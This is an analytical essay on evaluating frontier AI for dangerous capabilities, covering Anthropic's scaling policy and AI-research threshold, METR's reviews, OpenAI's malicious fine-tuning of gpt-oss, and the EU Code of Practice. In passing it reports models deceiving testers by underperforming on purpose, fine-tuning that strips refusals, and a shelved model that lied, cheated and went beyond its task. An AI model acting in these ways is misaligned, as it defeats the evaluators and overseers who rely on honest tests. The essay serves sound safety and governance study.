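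The clearest example was biology, where Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But high scores on knowledge tests didn't show that the models would help someone in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If a trial took six months and a new model came out every two and a half months, the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the results would be about two models out of date.

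Late results are better evidence of a newer model's risk than of its safety. If an old model gives novices substantial help, a stronger successor very probably does too, but if the old model gives no help, evaluators learn little about its successor.

The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces *risk reports*, published every three to six months, in which the company describes its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out important information.

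Anthropic has updated the policy four more times. The April changes clarified the AI research threshold and let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews. In May the company revised its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, from July, revised the AI research threshold again and required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public risk report. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) still treated this version as the latest in early November.

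None of these versions restored a numerical buffer. Anthropic does suggest that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for AI research, with less demanding safeguards, and these would in effect be yellow lines.

### How long a crossing can go unnoticed

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of testing as AI abilities grow. In this model, estimates of danger can be too low, and evaluators can notice late that an AI system has crossed a threshold. The first failure can cause the second, because an estimate that is too low reaches the threshold after the true ability does.

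A simple version shows by how much. Suppose true ability on the hacking test rises by v points a month from one model to the next, and the measured score is always G points lower. The score then reaches the threshold G/v months late. If evaluators test every D months, they wait another D/2 months on average for the next test:

average delay = G/v + D/2

During that time true ability keeps rising, and by the time evaluators notice, it has passed the threshold by G + vD/2 points. With the 14-point elicitation gap from the hacking test and a test every six months, the results are:

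| Growth in ability per month | Average delay | Points past the threshold when noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 10 months | 20 |
| 4 points | 6.5 months | 26 |
| 8 points | 4.75 months | 38 |

Faster progress shortens the delay but makes it more dangerous, since the model is further past the threshold when anyone finds out.

A yellow line can prevent late detection if it is low enough. With growth of 4 points a month, the buffer must cover the 14-point gap plus six months of growth to ensure a timely warning. That is 38 points, which puts the yellow line at 12%. Testing every three months would allow a yellow line at 24%.

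In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often rather than well. In this example the change allows up to 12 more points of growth between assessments, so it helps only if better elicitation closes almost all of the 14-point gap. If growth were 1 point a month, closing 3 points would be enough. The longer interval was therefore easier to justify when progress was slower. Anthropic kept a second trigger, a fourfold increase in effective compute, which brings the assessment forward when training speeds up.

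Bova and colleagues also attribute poor detection to uncertainty about how abilities develop and to competition between developers. In the simple version, this uncertainty makes v and G hard to estimate, while competition raises v and leaves less time for elicitation.

A threshold for the pace of progress adds another delay, because measuring a pace takes time. Suppose the pace doubles overnight, and evaluators measure the average over the past 12 months. After k months, up to 12, their estimate is (1 + k/12) times the old pace. It reaches 1.5 times the old pace after six months and twice the old pace after a year.

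### A threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research addresses the concern that models could speed up the development of better models until safety work can't keep up. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force. But it said that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

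In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support even the conclusion that Anthropic did reach. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. According to METR, outsiders could not easily check the rest because the report depended heavily on non-public evidence.

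Under the July version, one or more models can meet the threshold in two ways. They could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

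Doubling the rate of progress is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, a ninefold gain in a year becomes an 81-fold gain, which is two years' progress in one. The July version also excludes a case that worried some readers, in which AI tools double the pace of progress but other obstacles halve it. The overall pace would be unchanged, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. The company says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has "proven difficult to operationalize".

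In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the private version's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known that the estimate was within 2% of the threshold.

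METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but may already have crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

### METR's assessment of 5 November

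METR had unusually good access for a fuller study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

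The main evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but is very unsure of that figure. On a simple reading, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

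An average of 1.9 over roughly a year fits several histories. The pace may have been 1.9 throughout, or it may have climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8, in which case Anthropic passed the threshold months ago. A single large jump followed by a return to the old pace could also produce that average. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest a jump at Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. If so, anyone who relied on public models would have noticed the acceleration later than Anthropic did.

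Cotra, who did not take part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Others can't easily check her conclusion or METR's, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, but it means that publishing better evidence about acceleration could add to the acceleration.

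### Declared met by expectation

Zinner traces how Anthropic's position changed in its filings as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

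A day earlier, Anthropic had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. This judgment is compatible with the later statement because it applies only to that model, while the later statement is about the company's future pace.

Acting on expected progress is sensible, because a company that waits for a 12-month average to reach 2 will add its safeguards up to a year after the pace doubles. But a forecast is harder to check than a score. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts were among the material it kept METR from publishing.

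A false alarm here would do fairly little harm, because meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop development. Its plans at this level include doing ambitious security research, recording all critical AI development and using other AI systems to search the records for signs of trouble, systematically testing its models' alignment, and finding more jailbreaks through red-teaming than its bug-bounty participants find.

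It is less clear whether the declaration makes outside reviews mandatory. The policy requires them for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models, defined as those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the AI research threshold. Read literally, the policy would let Anthropic declare the threshold met because of its expected pace and still have no model that counts as highly capable.

### What critics want and what Anthropic says it can't give

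Critics have objected since 2024 that Anthropic's commitments were becoming vaguer. In October of that year, SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates developers' safety policies, argued in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy Update Makes a Step Backwards* that the company had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions. It is much harder for an outsider to check whether a model is "sufficiently far" from danger than whether a company kept a sixfold buffer. Qualitative descriptions may also be easier for a company under commercial pressure to reinterpret.

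Anthropic replies that the numbers would have been falsely precise. In 2024 it said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right buffer, and in 2026 it said it could not say decisively whether some models had crossed a threshold. The lack of any reliable rule for turning a best score into an upper bound supports much of this argument.

The AI research threshold partly supports both sides. Although it contains a number, 2, Anthropic and METR could not agree on whether the company had crossed it. But the number did let METR show that the figure Anthropic publicly described as "less than 2" was 1.97. Without it, readers would have had only Anthropic's word that the acceleration was not yet dramatic.

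A numerical threshold also needs a rule for uncertain results. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would not trigger action at a company that waits until the whole interval is above 2, but it would at a company that acts unless the whole interval is below 2. Anthropic used the second approach for Opus 4, and could adopt it for AI research without any advance in the science of evaluation.

The other complaint is about what happens after a threshold is crossed. Until 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It now says it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, though it promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It also points out that no single company can currently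 meet the highest security standards.

This argument may be right, but it doesn't follow from the uncertainty of the tests. In 2025 Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason to add safeguards that it could implement. In 2026 it listed uncertainty, the political climate and the difficulty of the highest requirements as reasons for restructuring the policy. Better tests would resolve only the uncertainty. If METR had measured an acceleration of 3 with no margin of error, Anthropic would still have had the same reasons not to pause alone.

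## OpenAI's release of open weights, which cannot be recalled

When Anthropic couldn't show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below a threshold, it released the model with added safeguards. A developer loses that option when it publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, train the model further and run it without monitoring. The developer also can't recall the weights after publishing them.

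A safety claim about published weights has to hold for as long as anyone might use them, while a claim about a hosted model only has to hold until the next test. Suppose better methods would add 5 points a year to the 31% on the hacking test. A developer who hosts the model and retests it every three months would notice by the time the score was about a point past the 50% threshold. If the weights are public, the score still crosses the threshold in the fourth year, but the developer can do nothing about it. The safety margin therefore has to cover years of other people's progress as well as whatever the testers missed.

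By the fourth year, the old model may matter less, but only because attackers have switched to a stronger, more dangerous model that someone has since released.

### Training a model for misuse before releasing it

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model on 5 August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had often estimated misuse by counting how many dangerous requests the model refused, but that count applies only to the version they released. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before its release, which they call *malicious fine-tuning*.

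They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of several million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The budget is generous compared with the original training, which took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0%. They then trained one version on biology with a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles with a terminal. For comparison, they used OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

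Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and scored lower on the other three. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't try its browser in 74% of attempts. Most failures came from poor time management, mishandled tools and giving up too early, which a better scaffold might fix.

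No model completed any of the five simulated network tests unaided. OpenAI ran 30 trials per test, and by the zero-success rule, 30 failures imply only that the success rate is below about 10% per attempt. OpenAI acknowledged that its hacking scores were probably lower bounds on what the models could do.

Wallace and colleagues also tried using more computing power on each question. In biology, they had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, which didn't help. This is weak evidence that the model had reached its ceiling, since voting can't fix a question on which the most common answer is wrong. On professional-level hacking puzzles, more attempts did help, and the researchers estimated from a fitted curve that 367 attempts per puzzle would solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws,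 but would risk detection when attacking a live system.

### Below the threshold, or little worse than the rest

OpenAI gave two arguments for the release. The *threshold argument* was that even the fine-tuned model stayed below High capability, the level at which OpenAI requires safeguards before release. The *marginal-risk argument* was that the model added little to what people could already do with other open models.

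The threshold argument relied heavily on o3. Fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored no higher than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. But both models' scores were only the best that OpenAI had obtained so far, and o3 was not far below the threshold. METR (2025), which reviewed the fine-tuning method, noted that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, so much of the case for placing o3 below High depended on that test.

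Outsiders can't easily check how much. OpenAI told METR that it had preregistered internal thresholds for High capability in biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain its reasoning.

The search for better elicitation was also short. OpenAI asked METR and other reviewers only for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. The reviewers made 22, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined a recommendation to run all its evaluations with a stronger scaffold, which takes the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain. OpenAI may be right, but outsiders have had far longer to try it.

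Wallace and colleagues list other things they might have missed. Their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. METR adds a case the study deliberately left out, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the result for others to build on.

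Better elicitation is less likely to undermine the marginal-risk argument than the claim that gpt-oss falls below the High threshold. Suppose High begins at 70 points on some test, fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 60 and the best rival open model scores 57. If a new method adds 15 points to every open model's score, gpt-oss rises to 75 and crosses the threshold, but its lead is still 3 points. The lead grows only if gpt-oss gains more from the method than its best rival does.

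OpenAI also compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with rivals that nobody had fine-tuned. The rivals' scores were probably further below their limits, so gpt-oss's true lead may have been smaller than the measured one. On most biology tests, fine-tuned gpt-oss matched the best rival or scored slightly higher, though it had a clear lead on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. The scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run, and a model that is easier to run will reach more people. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card.

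The main trouble with the marginal-risk argument is that every developer can use it in turn. If the best open model scores 57 and each new release adds 3 points, the fifth release reaches 72, even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

Better elicitation is a serious problem for the threshold argument, the one that could have shown that the release was safe. The marginal-risk argument is more likely to hold, but it would hold even if every open model were dangerous.

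### After the download

Comparisons of open models still include refusal scores. In July 2026, *BioTIER* (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b a score of 47.1% for refusing dangerous biology requests, the highest of any open model it tested. The score helps predict how the model will respond to a casual user, but it has little bearing on an attacker who can train the model, since OpenAI had already shown that training could remove nearly all refusals.

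Developers can try to build defences into the weights, but *A Few Steps Further* (2026) finds that these erode as others train the model further. Outsiders can also add ability through further training. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families became more capable at dangerous tasks this way. Neither paper shows that anyone has pushed gpt-oss past High, and that would be hard to establish while the criteria are secret.

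Other developers can copy OpenAI's method. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2026) assesses a Meta model in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and cites OpenAI's model card. For any model with public weights, the most important scores in such a report are those measured after hostile fine-tuning.

### When another test is worth its cost

A developer can't test forever, and economists have a standard way to decide when to stop. A test is worth running if it might change the decision and the expected gain from changing it exceeds the cost of the test.

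Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 units and, if the model is dangerous, also causes 300 units of harm. The model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Each test reduces the total value by 1, has an 80% chance of revealing any danger that earlier tests missed, and never flags a safe model as dangerous. Without testing, the expected value of releasing is 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5, so the developer should keep the model private.

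If the developer runs n tests and releases the model only if all of them are clean, a safe model brings 10 and a dangerous one that slips through brings 10 − 300 = −290. The expected value, before paying for the tests, is

V(n) = 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2^n × 290 = 9.5 − 14.5 × 0.2^n

| Tests | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Value before test costs | Value after test costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
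| 1 | 1% | 6.60 | 5.60 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 8.92 | 6.92 |
| 3 | 0.04% | 9.38 | 6.38 |

The first test makes the release worthwhile, which it wasn't before. The second adds 2.32 at a cost of 1. A third would add only 0.46, so the developer should stop after two and release the model if both are clean.

This result depends on the 80%, so it may not be the stopping rule that limit-only quantities lack. The next table repeats the calculation for tests of different quality.

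| Danger found by each test | Best number of tests | Value after test costs | Chance the model is dangerous after clean tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 1 | 7.78 | 0.3% |
| 80% | 2 | 6.92 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3 | 4.69 | 0.7% |
| 30% | 5 | 2.06 | 0.9% |
| 20% | none, and no release | 0 | – |

If each test finds only 20% of the remaining danger, no number of tests makes the release worthwhile. A developer who wrongly believes each test finds 80% will run two tests, see two clean results and release the model, thinking it has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous when the chance is 3.3%.

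To know which row is right, the developer would have to know how much danger the tests leave undiscovered, and a search that has found nothing can't reveal that. The closest available evidence is the recovery rates measured on planted abilities, which ranged from at most 19% to above 90% depending on the lock. That range is consistent with both releasing after two tests and never releasing.

Repeated tests by the same team make matters worse, since the team will tend to miss the same things again. Suppose the first test finds 80% of the danger but a repeat would find only 10% of what is left. The repeat is worth 0.29 and costs 1, so the developer should stop after one test. The developer stops because the next test is poor, even though the risk of a dangerous release is still 1%. It would be better to pay for a different method or team, which is the best reason for outside reviews like METR's.

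### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. If more information is coming, waiting has an extra value, because someone who waits can still choose either option later. Expected benefits that exceed expected costs are therefore not enough to justify developing the area, even for a decision-maker who has no particular dislike of risk.

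Waiting a year to release a model can reveal dangers that no current test would find. Suppose two clean tests have left a 0.2% chance of the kind of danger they look for, and there is a further 1% chance of danger that only next year's methods will reveal. Releasing now is worth 10 − 0.012 × 300 = 6.4. Waiting a year reduces the benefit from 10 to 8, but the developer would then discover the extra danger if it exists. Waiting is therefore worth 0.99 × 8 − 0.002 × 300, or about 7.3. The developer should wait, although releasing now also has a positive expected value.

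The same reasoning could justify waiting again next year, and the year after that, until the expected benefit of another year is smaller than the loss from the delay. If a second year would uncover only a 0.5% chance of danger, it would be worth about 1.5, which is less than the 2 lost by waiting. But the developer has to guess how much each year will reveal, and so still has to assume a rate of convergence.

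The rival models Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, and OpenAI added them to its comparison. This strengthened the argument that gpt-oss added little risk beyond that of existing models, but it didn't make gpt-oss any safer. A developer that waits long enough for others to release their models first can usually make the same argument.

A developer could also host the model for a year before publishing its weights. Customers would get much of the benefit in the meantime, and the developer could let vetted researchers fine-tune the model and see what they can get it to do. This would miss attackers who save their best methods for a copy that nobody monitors, but it would give outsiders more than 14 business days.

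### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced an easier decision in September 2026. It had launched GPT-6 Astra that month and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was expected to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had fallen short on safety. The model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to go beyond its assigned task. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

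OpenAI didn't need to know the limit of anything to make this decision, because its tests had found a problem. The drawbacks of caution were also fairly small, since customers still had GPT-6 Astra and waited only until November for something better.

Releasing the November model was harder to justify because it relied on tests that had not found enough problems to stop the release. Anyone judging those results should also count the candidates that failed earlier, as with repaired reactor software.

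If GPT-6.2 Astra turns out to be dangerous, OpenAI can restrict or withdraw it. If this cut the harm in the worked example from 300 to 30, releasing without any test would be worth 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8.5, and releasing after one clean test would be worth 8.3, so even one test would lower the expected value. Developers still have good reasons to test hosted models, because some harm happens before anyone notices it, and if someone steals the weights, the release becomes as permanent as that of gpt-oss.

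The figure of 30 has another interpretation. A company that publishes dangerous weights might bear only a tenth of the harm, while other people bear the rest. If it counted only its own losses, it would reach the same answer and release the weights untested. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with taking its duty seriously but argues that a private company should not be making such decisions. The argument is stronger for open weights because nobody can correct the company's mistake after release.

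## How hard the EU Code of Practice makes developers test

In the European Union, developers no longer decide entirely by themselves how much testing is enough. The AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce *systemic risks* (broadly, risks of large-scale harm), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how a company can meet these duties.

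Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not listed as a signatory. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but can show compliance in other ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signing brings a "presumption of conformity", but according to the Code itself, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

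The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They include requests for information, access to models, and recalls, according to the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). A company with a global turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

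### The effort the Code requires

Under Appendix 3.2 of the safety chapter, developers must use elicitation techniques that are at least "state of the art". These must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of a model deceiving its testers, for example by scoring low on purpose. Such techniques include giving the model more computing power per attempt, improving its scaffold and tools, and fine-tuning it.

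The appendix also requires testers, at a minimum, to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in each risk scenario and to match how customers will use the model, including any scaffolds and tools the developer plans to offer.

The chapter also requires that evaluators have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, enough engineering support to fix bugs or refusals that would artificially lower the score, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty.

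None of this requires a developer to find a model's limit. The Code does mention a "fully elicited" model in its reporting rules, but it refers the reader back to Appendix 3.2, so "fully" means "with the required effort". An inspector can therefore replace the question of whether testers have reached the limit with questions that have answers. For the developer whose model scored 31% on the hacking test, they might be:

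| Question | Evidence to check | The 31% test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did testers use the best known methods? | The methods tried, compared with current research | One scaffold, although a better one would add 14 points |
| Did they match realistic attackers? | The test budget and the attacker's likely budget | 8 million tokens per attempt, when $1,000 buys several attempts of 64 million |
| Did they match the product? | The scaffold and tools customers will get | A problem if customers get the better scaffold |
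| Did they have enough time? | The test schedule | A decision due within a week |

The developer would do badly on most of these questions, and the inspector could tell this without knowing whether the model's true ability is 35% or 90%.

### A safety margin with no set size

The Code requires developers to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also keep a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and for safeguards that attackers get around. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but it suggests using the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as evidence.

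Suppose a developer has released five earlier models, and better methods later raised their hacking scores by 3, 5, 6, 9 and 14 points. A new model scores 38% after proper elicitation, and the threshold is 50%. The model passes if the developer adds the average past increase, 7.4 points, which gives about 45%, but fails if it adds the largest, which gives 52%. Both margins use the historical record, and the developer has to explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

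Even the larger margin provides less protection than it seems to. If the new model resembles the earlier ones, there is a one in six chance that its error will be the largest of the six. Reducing that chance to one in 20 would take 19 earlier models, and methods and models change too quickly for such a long record to be very informative. The past errors are also only those that people have found so far.

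### When a developer must assess again

Developers must run a full assessment before release and repeat it if they have reasonable grounds to believe their justification no longer holds. Possible grounds include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, a serious incident, and a material improvement in evaluation methods. A better scaffold built by someone else can therefore require a new assessment even if the developer has changed nothing. If a deliberate change to the model triggers a new assessment, the developer must finish it before releasing the change.

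Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, including when the model's capabilities have not changed since the last report. This exception is awkward when tests give only a lower bound on capabilities, because a new method may show that the model could already do more than the last report found.

The rule about improved methods should cover that case, but it depends on the developer noticing. The Code makes noticing more likely by requiring developers to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access after release. These evaluators get the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

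### Where the standard can fail

Tying the required effort to the state of the art is useful because the requirement rises as research advances, without a change in the law. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond the "best practice" that developers accept among themselves, so companies can't easily agree on a low standard. But developers have no official list of state-of-the-art methods to consult when they release a model. A company that publishes a better elicitation method also raises the minimum it must meet itself, which gives it a reason to keep the method private.

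The experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office to supplement the Code with guidance as the field develops, according to their statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. The Office could, for example, set a minimum of 50 million tokens per attempt for hacking tests and review it every six months. Some developers would stop at exactly 50 million, but that would still be better than stopping at 8 million.

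To match an attacker's effort, a developer must also estimate the attacker's resources. For model theft, the Code describes a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It gives no such figures for misuse, so the developer chooses them when it writes the risk scenario. At $60 for a run of 50 million tokens, $600 buys an attacker ten runs and $60,000 buys a thousand. A developer that assumes the poorer attacker therefore has much less testing to do. The AI Office could reduce this problem by publishing a budget for each common scenario.

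A developer could also do everything the Code requires, use the best methods available, match every plausible attacker and still miss most of what its model can do. Fine-tuning is one of the techniques the Code names, and in the password experiments it recovered at most 19% of the ability hidden by one kind of lock.

Comparing models can carry an underestimate of one model's abilities over to the next. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe" if it scores no higher than an assessed model on light benchmarks and has no known differences that would materially raise the risk. Such a model doesn't need outside evaluators. If testers didn't draw out the first model's full abilities, the second may be released with the same hidden ability and fewer people looking for it.

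### Effort and results

Lawyers in France and some other countries distinguish duties of effort from duties of result. A surgeon has to operate competently but doesn't have to cure the patient, while a haulier has to deliver the goods. The Code's rules on elicitation create a duty of effort. The best defence of them is that a regulator can enforce such a duty before anything goes wrong.

If the law instead banned any model whose true ability on the hacking test was above 50%, a regulator could prove a violation only after someone, possibly an attacker, had got the model past 50%. A developer could never prove that it had complied. When the law requires a certain level of effort, the regulator can check on the day of release whether the developer's budget, methods and working hours meet the required standard.

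This is a good reply to the complaint that compliance doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't make a duty of result useless. A law could also make developers pay for serious harm however carefully they had tested. That would give them a reason to go beyond the minimum when they suspect it is too low.

A requirement to make an effort also has to exclude useless effort, such as a thousand runs with a broken tool. Developers must therefore give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If the tool failed in a third of the runs, there would be a 13% chance that none of the five samples came from a failed run. If it failed in a tenth, the chance would be 59%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 30 would reduce the 59% to about 4%.

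### What company frameworks promise

Developers describe much of this effort in published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The median overall score was 18%. Three criteria correspond roughly to the Code's rules on elicitation, reassessment and safety margins. The elicitation criterion is stricter than the Code because it requires a company to justify why its methods put an upper bound on what attackers could get from the model.

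| Developer | Elicitation matches attackers | Frequency of evaluation | Allowance for later improvements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 10% |
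| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI scored highest on explaining how it elicits abilities but scored zero on stating how often it would repeat the work. No company scored above 50% on allowing for later improvements, the criterion closest to a safety margin.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents rather than their testing, and a company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises. They worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten.

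The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reported practices with the Code's Appendix 3.2. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted flexible token limits in cyber tests and results from five attempts per task in some weapons tests. By July 2026 several companies had published fuller frameworks, but the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that these had "weak teeth". Some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

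OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. OpenAI also promises "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say how large they are.

OpenAI adds that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't prove it has. This is because the tests are proxy tasks, which may be easier than real attacks. Ruling out a threshold still depends on good elicitation, so OpenAI needs a margin of a specific size.

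### Disclosure in California and voluntary standards in Washington

OpenAI wrote the same framework to comply with California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. SB 53 makes a developer's promises enforceable, whereas the Code also sets a standard for what the developer must do.

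Disclosure lets outsiders compare companies, but penalties for broken promises can discourage companies from making precise ones. For example, a developer that promises 64 million tokens per attempt and stops at 50 million has clearly broken its promise, while one that promises "appropriate elicitation" and stops at 8 million can argue that it hasn't. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the framework and the model reports almost entirely unredacted, so a company can be vague in public but must still give the regulator the details.

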